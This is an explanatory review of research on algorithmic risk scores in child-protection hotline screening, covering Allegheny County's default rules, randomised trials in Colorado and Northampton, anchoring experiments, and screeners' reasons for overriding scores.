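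The falls lower down the table are harder to interpret. Low scores may have reassured screeners. But investigators can handle only so many families, so the extra investigations at the top may have left less time for other families. If so, the default caused some of the falls too. The COVID-19 pandemic also began partway through the later period, which closed schools and reduced the number of calls.

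To check for such outside influences, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked at the reports of abuse and severe neglect that the county must investigate whatever the score. The share of children removed from home within 180 days fell by a third both among discretionary reports that staff screened in and among these mandatory investigations, so most of the fall probably had causes other than the score. The same check cannot be made for the screening decision itself, because staff investigate every report in the comparison group.

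The second evaluation also offers some evidence on whether the overrides were sensible. With the later version, staff closed the reports of 928 children under the high-risk protocol, and 2.8 percent of these children, or about 26, were in foster care or otherwise out of their homes within 180 days. Among the high-risk children whom the county investigated, the figure was 9.3 percent. Staff seem to have closed the less dangerous cases, although closed reports would lead to fewer removals even if staff had picked them at random, because removal usually follows an investigation.

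### Racial disparities

Staff had long investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about White children. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) asked whether the tool changed this in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The paper discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract and still work with the county. Rittenhouse did not help design the tool.

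The analysis covered 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding families with an open case. It compared reports involving Black children with reports involving White children. This design can show whether the tool changed the gap in decisions between the two groups, provided that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. It cannot show how much the tool changed decisions overall, because the tool affected both groups.

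Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and shrank by 3.1. It shrank most among reports scoring 18 to 20, from about 9 points by 6. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that the default reduced the role of bias.

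A default recommendation to investigate can narrow the racial gap in investigation rates without making screeners less biased. Suppose screeners investigate 60 of every 100 high-scoring reports about Black children and 50 of every 100 about White children. If the default leads them to investigate half of the reports they would have closed, the rates become 80 and 75 per 100, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5.

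Other analyses disagree about the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compared Black children with all others in a smaller sample ending in 2017, found it unchanged at 9 points. In their second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that it narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points when they adjusted for risk scores and other characteristics, but grew from about 7 points to 13 when they did not. Black and White children with similar scores may therefore have received more equal treatment even as the overall gap in their investigation rates grew. The change in policy on open cases may account for some of that growth.

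The default also traded one kind of error for another. Among the highest-scoring reports, Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer cases in which staff closed a report and a child then entered foster care within six months, but more investigations that did not lead to foster care. They argue that the trade-off is worthwhile, because leaving a child in serious danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation, and because some families receive help without losing a child. Their data cannot settle this, since they do not measure how much an investigation harms a family.

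For removals from home, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also use mandatory investigations as a second comparison group. The gap in removal rates between Black and White children shrank by 1.7 percentage points more among discretionary reports than among mandatory ones, a reduction of about half the earlier gap. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Because caseworkers do not see the score, any effect must come from a change in which families the county investigates.

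It is less clear that the flag caused these changes. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the software fault affected only a small fraction of reports, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of reports had wrong scores and about two-thirds of those that should have been flagged were not. Rittenhouse and colleagues grouped reports by a recalculated score, so the fault does not distort their groups. But for over a year, many reports in their highest group had no default recommendation. Either a working flag has a larger effect than they measured, or something else also narrowed the gap.

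### A county with a score but no default

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Vaithianathan, who co-designed the Allegheny tool, is again an author. In this county, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss as many as four reports an hour. They can close a report, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. The supervisor's screen shows a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a category from "very low" to "very high". None of these sets a default, so researchers can study the effect of the information alone.

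Because of a technical limit in the case management system, the score was available in morning meetings but not afternoon meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan had about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child named in one report. Their main estimates use subsets of about 22,800 and 6,800 observations, partly because records of who attended the meetings were incomplete.

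Haim and Vaithianathan planned to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, a design known as difference-in-differences. If morning teams had always been stricter, the comparison would remove that difference. However, it requires knowing which session handled each report before the launch, and the timestamps were too unreliable to establish this. They present the design as their main method but acknowledge among the limitations that they could not carry it out in its standard form. Instead, they adjusted for supervisor, date and type of report.

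After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. With adjustments, the estimated difference reverses to a small fall in screen-ins when the score was available, so the estimates depend heavily on those adjustments.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to close more low-risk reports and had no effect on high-risk ones. When the score was available, screen-ins fell by about 4 percentage points in the two lowest risk categories, though in the most fully adjusted model the fall could be due to chance. The same model implies a rise of about 5 points in the second-highest category. A separate analysis based on whether teams actually used the score shows more clearly that it had no effect at high risk, but this evidence is weaker because supervisors chose when to consult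 the score and may have done so for unusual cases.

### Whether the influence lasted

In the western county, the effects appeared mostly in the early months and then faded, even though supervisors consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff either learned to disregard the score or used what they had learned from it in their own judgments. They also consider whether the model became less accurate.

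If staff learned from the score, the study's design would hide the score's effect. Staff choose sessions that suit their schedules, so the same people could see scores in the morning and apply what they had learned in an afternoon session without them. The two sessions would become more alike, and the score would seem to have lost its influence. Haim and Vaithianathan think staff saw too few scores for this to matter much.

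Some of the early gain in Allegheny County faded too. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that the accuracy of screen-ins started about 10 points above its earlier trend and was about 6 points above it 15 months later, although the decline was not statistically significant. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in screening dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports, where the default applied. This pattern would make sense if people get used to a number but have to deal with an approval requirement every time, though two counties and three different outcomes are not enough to establish that explanation.

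### Separating the number from the default

A study that compares all decisions before and after a launch measures the combined effect of the number, the default and every accompanying policy change. Comparing groups of reports with and without the default, as in the table above, separates these effects better, but the groups differ in risk and other policies may affect them differently. Comparing the western county's morning and afternoon meetings isolates the effect of the number only if the meetings were otherwise comparable.

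A regression discontinuity design avoids some of these problems by comparing reports just below a threshold with reports just above it. The two groups have nearly the same predicted risk, so a jump in investigations at the threshold must come from whatever changes there. Haim and Vaithianathan used this method to test whether staff treated the colours as recommendations. They found no jump at most of the thresholds. Where the label changed from "high" to "very high" and the colour from orange to red, teams screened in more of the reports just above the threshold and ordered more formal investigations. Where the label changed from "very low" to "low", they unexpectedly screened in fewer. With four thresholds and more than one outcome, either result could be a coincidence.

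The same method would be more informative at Allegheny's threshold for the high-risk protocol, because reports above it are also harder to close. Rittenhouse and others are already studying children near that threshold to learn how investigations affect them. But a jump at the threshold could not be attributed solely to the extra effort of closing a report. Screeners see the number 17 just below the threshold and the words "high-risk protocol" with no number just above it, and the alarming label could itself affect their decisions. To separate the two effects, the county would have to use the same label with and without the approval requirement.

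The low-risk protocol offers a rough comparison, since it recommends closing a report but lets screeners investigate without approval. Screen-ins fell by 12 percentage points under this protocol and by 9 in the neighbouring group, where staff saw only a number. The recommendation may therefore have added little when screeners were free to refuse it. But low-risk reports already had the lowest rate of investigation, so that rate had less room to fall. Relative to each group's starting rate, screen-ins fell more under the protocol (38 percent) than in the neighbouring group (26 percent).

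## Randomised trials of showing people a score

A randomised trial avoids the weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons by randomly choosing which families' scores staff see. The two groups of families should then be similar apart from chance, so researchers can attribute differences in how staff treat them, or in how the children fare, to staff seeing the score. Researchers have run at least three such trials in US child protection agencies, and the two larger ones suggest different ways staff use a score.

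### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The county's teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to review new reports. One member looks up records while another types notes, and the team must decide unanimously. Teams investigate about 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally.

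Vaithianathan, who co-designed Allegheny's tool, developed this one with her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) in New Zealand. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years, and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. A chart converted scores into probabilities, from under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 to 48 percent for a 20. The model did not use the new allegation, and neither did the first version of Allegheny's. Unlike Allegheny's tool, it set no default, and a team could disregard any score without asking for approval.

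The trial randomised households, and a family reported again kept its assignment. Teams looked up every report in the tool, but the screen showed no score for control families. Managers encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require it. The notes record a score for 73 percent of the children who had one available, which probably understates how often teams consulted it because note-takers sometimes forget. Grimon and Mills compared all families assigned to the score with all families assigned to no score, whether or not the team looked, so the result does not depend on which scores staff chose to consult, as it might in the western county.

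Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state. Child welfare staff do not produce these records, so a worker who defers to the score cannot make the score look accurate. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. They then averaged the six into a harm index, measured in standard deviations (the typical distance from the average).

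| Outcome per child | Without the score | Change with the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority visits, such as emergencies | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or other substances | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
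| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six outcomes fell, but no single fall was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval for injury admissions runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The clearest result was a fall in the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index, from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. Chance would rarely produce this result (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

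The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists publicly record their planned analyses, listed injuries among the outcomes from the start. The researchers added a more detailed list of hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They had not specified how to combine the outcomes, and the choice makes some difference. A plain count of visits in any of the six categories fell by 13 percent (p = 0.10).

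The analysis also left out about a third of the randomised children, for reasons that included siblings already in the trial and a software error that overwrote some assignments. The remaining groups were similar at the start. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the score, the team tried to see it but could not because the tool was temporarily down, and those children fared much like the control group. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but its size is uncertain.

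### Better outcomes without closer adherence

Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, with or without the tool, and total investigations stayed the same. This rules out the simplest explanation, that teams investigated more of the high-scoring children. An earlier draft of the paper reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to favour high scores, but this came from including 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where the tool was never used. Judged by a measure of adherence such as Allegheny's concurrence rate, the score would seem to have had no influence.

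But the teams were choosing different children to investigate. Among children whose reports they closed, the later harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score had been available, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups of families were equally at risk before the meetings, and teams closed about the same share of reports in each, so teams with the score had probably closed safer reports and investigated more dangerous ones. Some families whose reports were closed still received a voluntary service or a visit, and better use of these may explain part of the difference.

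The investigations support the same conclusion. Investigators found an injury on 6 percent of the children they visited in the control group, and on about 11 percent of those they visited when the team had seen the score. The investigators did not have the tool, so they were not looking harder because of a high score.

An invented example shows how both things can be true. A team has time to investigate only one of two reports, each with a score of 18. In the first, a neighbour repeats a complaint about an untidy house that an investigator looked into four months ago. In the second, a mother with a similar history has just let a violent former partner move back in. If the team switches from the first report to the second, it makes a better decision, but the number of children it investigates with a score of 18 stays the same.

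The score could not have made that choice, because it ranks children by risk, and risk is only part of what the team needs to know:

benefit of investigating = harm if nobody investigates − harm if someone does

At best, the score is a guide to a child's expected harm without an investigation. Suppose one child's expected harm is 10 without an investigation and 9 with one, while another's is 6 without and 2 with. A ranking by risk puts the first child higher, but an investigation would prevent four times as much harm to the second. This is a practical concern in Colorado, where 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. State law also requires teams to investigate some allegations however low the score, and bars them from investigating a family, even one with a long history, if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

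How closely teams follow the score is therefore not a reliable measure of how good their decisions are. Grimon and Mills think the teams were weighing the benefit of a visit as well as the level of risk. They inferred this from the pattern of results and did not test it directly.

Alternatively, the number itself may hardly have mattered, and seeing any score may have reminded the team to think about the family's history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. Their original plan in the AEA RCT Registry would have helped, because it included a group of families for whom teams saw the reasons behind the score but not the score. The researchers dropped the explanations because the county agency found them impractical, so the trial also cannot show whether explanations make teams more or less deferential.

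Decisions did move towards the score for Black children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Still, following a score can correct a human error as well as introduce a new one.

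### What changed in the discussions

If the teams used the score to direct their attention, their notes should differ from those of teams that didn't see one. Grimon and Mills used software to sort the notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could predict which teams had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Given one set of notes from each group, the method would identify the set from the team that had seen a score about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

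When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to contain words about siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). The increase in time-related words appeared among children with medium and high scores, who had more history to discuss. This fits the idea that the score summarised the past and left teams freer to ask what had changed.

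This is thin evidence for that idea, though. A word such as "last" or "kids" can turn up in a careless discussion as easily as in a careful one. The plan added to the registry in 2022 singled out a different question, whether teams became more sensitive to the severity of the allegation, including signs of injury. Only terms such as "emergency" in the published word lists relate to that question. Notes also contain only what someone chose to type. Transcripts can show more of the reasoning in the kind of discussion that *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues) examined.

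The pattern of benefits is stronger evidence that teams were not copying the score. The reduction in harm was almost entirely among complicated reports: those whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", those that took the team at least 15 minutes, and those about children with a recent, worrying hospital visit. For other reports the effect was close to zero. Copying the score would not particularly explain why the benefits were concentrated where teams were least sure what to do, unless they copied it only when in doubt. That is unlikely, because the rate of investigation at high scores did not change.

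Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving the new allegation out of the model helped, because staff knew exactly what they had to add. Allegheny County has included the allegation in its model since 2018. Neither county compared the two designs, so it is unclear which keeps staff more alert.

### Whether more deference would have helped

Teams might have done better still by following the score more closely. Letting the score alone decide would have been illegal, so the trial had no group of families treated that way, and Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent. This gives four combinations of the team's real decision and the imagined one.

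| Team's decision | Score-only decision | Harm assumed under the score-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Close | Close | As recorded |
| Investigate | Close | As recorded, on the assumption that losing the investigation did no damage |
| Close | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit, but never below the lowest possible value |

The benefit in the last row is unknown, so they tried a range of values, applying each one equally to every child. With an assumed benefit of 0.5, a child whose recorded harm was 0.8 would have had 0.3. The two bottom rows heavily favour the score because they treat investigations as helping the children it would have added but doing nothing for those it would have dropped.

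Even so, the score-only rule did not do better than the teams with access to the score for any benefit below one standard deviation, which is twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The teams did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Because the assumptions favoured the rule, full automation would probably have done worse than this estimate. Automation is therefore unlikely to have been much better than the teams, which is a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation.

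The comparison of who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions, because it does not depend on the effects of investigation. Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated considerably more often under a score-only rule than they were under the teams' decisions.

In the other exercise, Grimon and Mills considered a smaller step, a rule that the county must investigate every child above a certain score. Allegheny's high-risk protocol is a softer version. Such a rule can only help children whose reports the teams would otherwise close, so they looked at what happened to those children. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A mandatory investigation might well have helped some of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1, which left much less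 harm for a rule to prevent. The teams achieved this without investigating a larger share of the highest-scoring children.

The fall is large but imprecisely estimated (p = 0.07) because few children score 20. The exercise also treats the harm a child suffered as a measure of what an investigation could have prevented, which again confuses risk with benefit. It also describes a county where staff used the tool willingly. Where staff ignore the score, closed reports at the top of the scale might look more like those in Colorado's control group, and a default would be more useful.

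The study belongs to a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, so independent replication would be valuable. An earlier trial of a similar tool in another agency could not provide it. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2022) found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which also randomised by team and day, so a family could be discussed with a score after one report and without one after the next. If half of all meetings have the score, a family reported four times has a 94 percent chance of being discussed with it at least once, which leaves few repeatedly reported families to serve as a control group.

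### The Northampton trial

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, staff seem to have moved their decisions towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For some referrals, the supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score along with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and made little difference for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

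The meaning of the rise in placements depends on what the score predicts. When CSDA (2021) announced that it would build the tool, it described the target only as future involvement with child welfare. County officials later said, in LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, that the model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home within the next year. The chance is roughly 1 percent in the lowest risk category and 38 percent in the highest. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, however, Baron says that a high score means a very high likelihood of removal "two years later". On either account, the score predicts placement, which is one of the outcomes that rose when supervisors saw the score.

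Suppose that, of every 100 children in the highest risk category, the county would place 38 in foster care without the score and places 45 with it. The seven extra children may have been in real danger that a busy supervisor would have missed. Or they may have been managing at home, and were placed because a high score made the people deciding more anxious about them. Better targeting, deference or a mixture of the two could produce the same figures. Any of these would also make the score look more accurate, because more of the children it ranked highest would have been placed.

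The fall in later reports favours better targeting, since a fall would be less likely if the extra placements and services had gone to families who did not need them. Better targeting would also fit Baron's description of the tool as "kind of nudging" supervisors to pay attention to a family without prescribing what to do. But even unnecessary placements can reduce later reports, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report. The most informative comparison would be among high-scoring children who stayed at home and received services. Hospital records would also help. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found improvements in health with no clear fall in later reports, and concluded that report counts are a noisy measure of a child's welfare.

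Low scores carry another risk. When the county demonstrated the tool to its council, supervisors were using it to check reports that a screener had already decided to close. LehighValleyNews.com reported that if the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file. That procedure invites errors of omission, because if the score is wrongly low, the supervisor may never read the file and notice a danger the screener missed. The county was still testing the tool then, and the trial by Baron and colleagues may have used a different procedure.

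The two counties' results are compatible. Colorado's teams saw the score when deciding whether to investigate, while Northampton's supervisors saw it when deciding where to look more closely. Too few children entered foster care in the Colorado county for the trial to detect even a large change in placements. In Northampton, services and placements changed. A score can apparently prompt people to think harder about a family, to act more often when the number is high, or both, depending on the decision they are making.

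### Experiments with wrong scores

Each trial compared showing a score with showing none, so it measured the average effect of all the scores the tool produced, good and bad. Neither trial deliberately showed anyone a wrong score. To isolate deference, researchers would have to randomly vary the score shown for the same child and see whether decisions followed it. Laboratory studies can do this, and Allegheny's software fault did something similar by accident, though not at random.

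A 2019 online experiment showed participants altered scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Participants read short profiles of 40 real defendants and rated each one's risk. One group saw the COMPAS scores lowered by three points and the other saw them raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants who saw the lowered scores gave an average rating of 3.88, and those who saw the raised scores gave the same defendants an average of 5.96. This difference of 2.08 points was at least a third of the gap between the scores shown to the two groups, which was never more than six points.

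Psychologists call this anchoring, when people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Giving the score some weight may have been reasonable here, because in a companion experiment with unaltered scores, COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for participants working alone. Yet seeing the real scores did not make participants more accurate. Together with the influence of false scores in the other experiment, this is a reason to doubt how well people can check an algorithm's predictions.

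Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether people rely on a tool more when it is right. They recruited 1,156 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Some participants saw no prediction from the tool, and the rest saw one in one of five formats. For each answer, Green and Chen calculated the tool's influence:

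influence = (participant's estimate − estimate without the tool) ÷ (tool's estimate − estimate without the tool)

If people without the tool put a defendant's risk at 40 percent, the tool's estimate is 60 percent and a participant answers 50 percent, the influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the tool, and 1 means they relied on it completely.

Ten tests, covering five formats in each of two subject areas, measured whether the tool influenced participants more when its predictions were better. Its influence rose with prediction quality in only one test, where participants judged loans and saw an explanation of the prediction. It fell in three and showed no relationship in six. Most formats still made people more accurate on average, though never as accurate as the tool alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between filling in the tool's prediction as the default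 answer and only displaying it. The best results came when participants gave their own estimate first and then revised it. Allegheny's screeners similarly rated risk before seeing the score.

The finding about reliance is weaker evidence against the participants than it seems, because the test was very hard to pass. Suppose the tool gives ten similar defendants a 30 percent risk, and three of them miss their trial or are arrested. Green and Chen would count the prediction as poor for those three and good for the other seven. Participants had almost no way to tell the three from the seven, because the profiles contained only the facts that the model had already used, plus the defendant's race and sex in the pretrial cases. This difficulty less easily explains the three tests in which people relied on the tool less as its predictions got better.

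Participants also responded to the tool differently depending on the defendant's race. When it gave a higher risk than people would have given on their own, its influence in the basic format was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. The gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.07 when participants made their own estimate first. In Colorado, by contrast, access to the score seems to have reduced unequal treatment, so the effect on fairness depends on the people and the procedure as well as on the model.

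Field staff should be better than these participants at catching errors. An Allegheny screener has the caller's account and the family's file, and members of a Colorado team have colleagues who may object. The participants had a paragraph of text and a possible $2 bonus. Green and Chen (2020) themselves warn in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that such experiments are no substitute for studying real decisions. The laboratory results are most relevant to screeners who have little to go on besides the score.

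Information and experience do not fully protect people from being influenced by a number. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents visited a house and read a detailed booklet about it before valuing it. The asking price printed in the booklet still influenced their valuations, about as much as it influenced those of business students. An asking price is a less subtle influence than a risk score, and misjudging a house's value is different from misjudging a child's safety.

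## What screeners say and write about overriding the score

Decision records show how often staff went against a score, but not why. To learn their reasons, researchers have recorded team meetings in Colorado and surveyed, interviewed and observed screeners in Allegheny County. People's accounts of their own decisions are imperfect evidence, because people may not know what influenced them or may give the reason that sounds most professional.

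### Recorded meetings in Colorado

A January 2026 study by Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings were part of the county's earlier trial of a risk score, a trial with too little statistical power to detect effects on children. The county videotaped 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool, and the researchers could transcribe 41 of them. Those meetings covered 207 reports, and the screening team could see the score for a randomly chosen subset. The transcripts record what people said, unlike the typed notes from the other Colorado trial. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool.

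Each team first reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and formed an initial view. The team opened the tool only after that, and it showed a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A review took 12 minutes on average, including just under 3 minutes of discussion before the score. The researchers sorted the remarks into themes twice, independently, and then resolved the differences.

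When the score matched the team's view, members noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Teams also disregarded scores in the middle of the scale. One team that was still undecided after its discussion looked up the score and found an 8, which did not help it decide. A member of another team called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen displayed the share of children at each score who later entered foster care, so a team could have chosen a percentage above which it would investigate, but none did.

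When a score contradicted the team, members usually explained it away. Their explanations were of three kinds:

- The model gave too much weight to history. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about drug use were old and the county had already investigated them.
- The model gave too much weight to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking. Team members themselves discounted drinking unless it put the child in danger, for instance because the parent drove drunk with the child in the car.
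- The model lacked context. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

A high score changed only two decisions, both from closing a report to investigating it. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 made a team member uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse. A score could change a decision only when it conflicted with the team's initial view, so the two changes should be compared with the number of such conflicts, not with all 207 reports.

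### Checking the score or justifying the decision

Eiermann and colleagues describe these explanations as rationalisations, with good reason. The teams had already reached a view when the score appeared, and they looked for flaws only in scores that disagreed with that view. Some explanations were also wrong about the model, which did not use parents' criminal records. Team members expected those records to raise the score, and one thought a score was probably low because the only history was a single drink-driving charge.

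But a team can explain the score poorly and still make a good decision about the child. One team member complained, correctly, that the score did not account for a child's new injury; the model did not use the new report. Forming a view before looking at the score may also have helped the teams, as it helped the participants in Green and Chen's experiments.

The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no relationship (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). They took this to confirm that teams rarely reconsidered, but decisions would be unrelated to the score whether teams had good reasons to depart from it or were making excuses. Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat pattern whether or not teams could see the score. The estimate is also imprecise, since the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about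 0.4 to 1.8 times as high for a report scoring ten points higher than another.

Researchers could separate checking from justification in several ways:

- They could note whether a team mentioned its reason before it saw the score. If someone had already said that the drug use was old, the team did not invent that reason to defend its decision. Existing transcripts would allow this test.
- They could rerun the model without the factor that the team blamed. If the score stays at 19 without the old records, the explanation is wrong.
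- They could alter some scores at random. People who check should object more often to wrong scores than to correct ones, while people who only defend their decisions will object to any score that contradicts them.
- They could follow the children whose reports the team closed, although closing a report also affects what the county later finds out.

Allegheny's software fault also altered scores, but by accident, and its results could not fully separate checking the score from ignoring it.

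### What Allegheny's staff knew about the model

In July 2021, researchers visited the Allegheny hotline to watch and interview nine screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examines how staff worked with the tool, using about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combines the interviews with several years of decision records. Because the two papers rely on the same 13 people, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers saw staff use the score in only 21 decisions, 7 by screeners and 14 by supervisors, so much of the evidence is what people said about their work.

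Most staff knew very little about how the model worked or what data it used, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain it. By contrast, in a 2017 survey for the county's process evaluation, published in 2019, 17 of 18 screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they understood what the score predicted, and 16 said they understood the data behind it. The model and some of the staff had changed by 2021, but people can also feel well informed about a score without knowing what raises or lowers it.

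The county had published the model's documentation online but deliberately told its own staff little about the model, so that they would not adjust the data they entered to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative and comparing the results. They correctly concluded, for example, that repeated reports raise the score. But many also believed that the score rises with the number of people named in a report, when the number of children lowers it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, but when the screener added allegations of neglect and substance use to a report, the score rose.

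Withholding information about the score from staff did not entirely prevent them from adjusting the data. One participant, who knew that allegations affected the score, was reluctant to enter too many if they would raise it unfairly. If a screener influences the score in this way and later agrees with it, the two judgments are not independent.

### Facts outside the model and different goals

Staff often overrode a score because of something the model could not take into account. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a score that seemed high because the tool had counted the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, staff investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account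 from a University of Minnesota research group, describes a screener who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's current situation.

These examples support De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that screeners catch errors by comparing the score with other information, but they don't show how often the screeners' inferences are right. For example, several screeners discounted high scores they blamed on "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Some of those parents presumably act out of spite, but some of their reports may still be true.

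In other cases, staff did not dispute the prediction but had a different question. The model predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years, while screeners ask whether the child is safe now. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report about a child with a score of 20 who was already in custody. The score may well have been an accurate estimate of the child's risk, but the screener wanted to close the report because an investigation would have achieved nothing.

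Surveys about confidence in the tool can miss the difference between the risks it predicts and immediate danger. In the 2017 survey, half of the 18 screeners said they were confident that the tool could accurately assess the risk of a child entering foster care or being the subject of another report. Full-time screeners were slightly less confident than part-time ones. A screener could be confident in those predictions and still override the score regularly, because neither outcome is the immediate danger screeners are trying to prevent.

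### Pressure to agree

Staff also had reasons to accept a score they doubted. Overriding the high-risk default required a written explanation, which they found tedious. Several told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree too often. County analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default. Staff knew of no official limit, but believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they had sent reports for investigation against their own judgment, and one did not want to be "accused of not using the tool". The interviews are good evidence that staff felt this pressure, but not that managers intended it.

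When staff objected to a score in writing, the replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some staff stopped objecting. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before. A falling override rate can therefore mean either that a model has improved or that people have given up objecting to its scores.

Caseworkers also created pressure in the other direction by complaining about investigations they considered unnecessary. The researchers watched a supervisor close a report with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work.

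People may also underestimate how much the score affects them. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers saw the same screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after a high score appeared, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to trigger the default, so this was a clear case of deference, which the researchers would have missed if they had relied on the screener's own account.

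Experience may also affect how closely screeners follow the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. Senior staff were also far more likely to investigate cases with the same score and other features. This may be because newer staff defer more to the score, or because senior staff have habits that the score does not reflect.

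### How overrides affected the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the score alone, investigating every child who scored 15 or more and no others. The gap in investigation rates between Black and White children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the decisions staff actually made.

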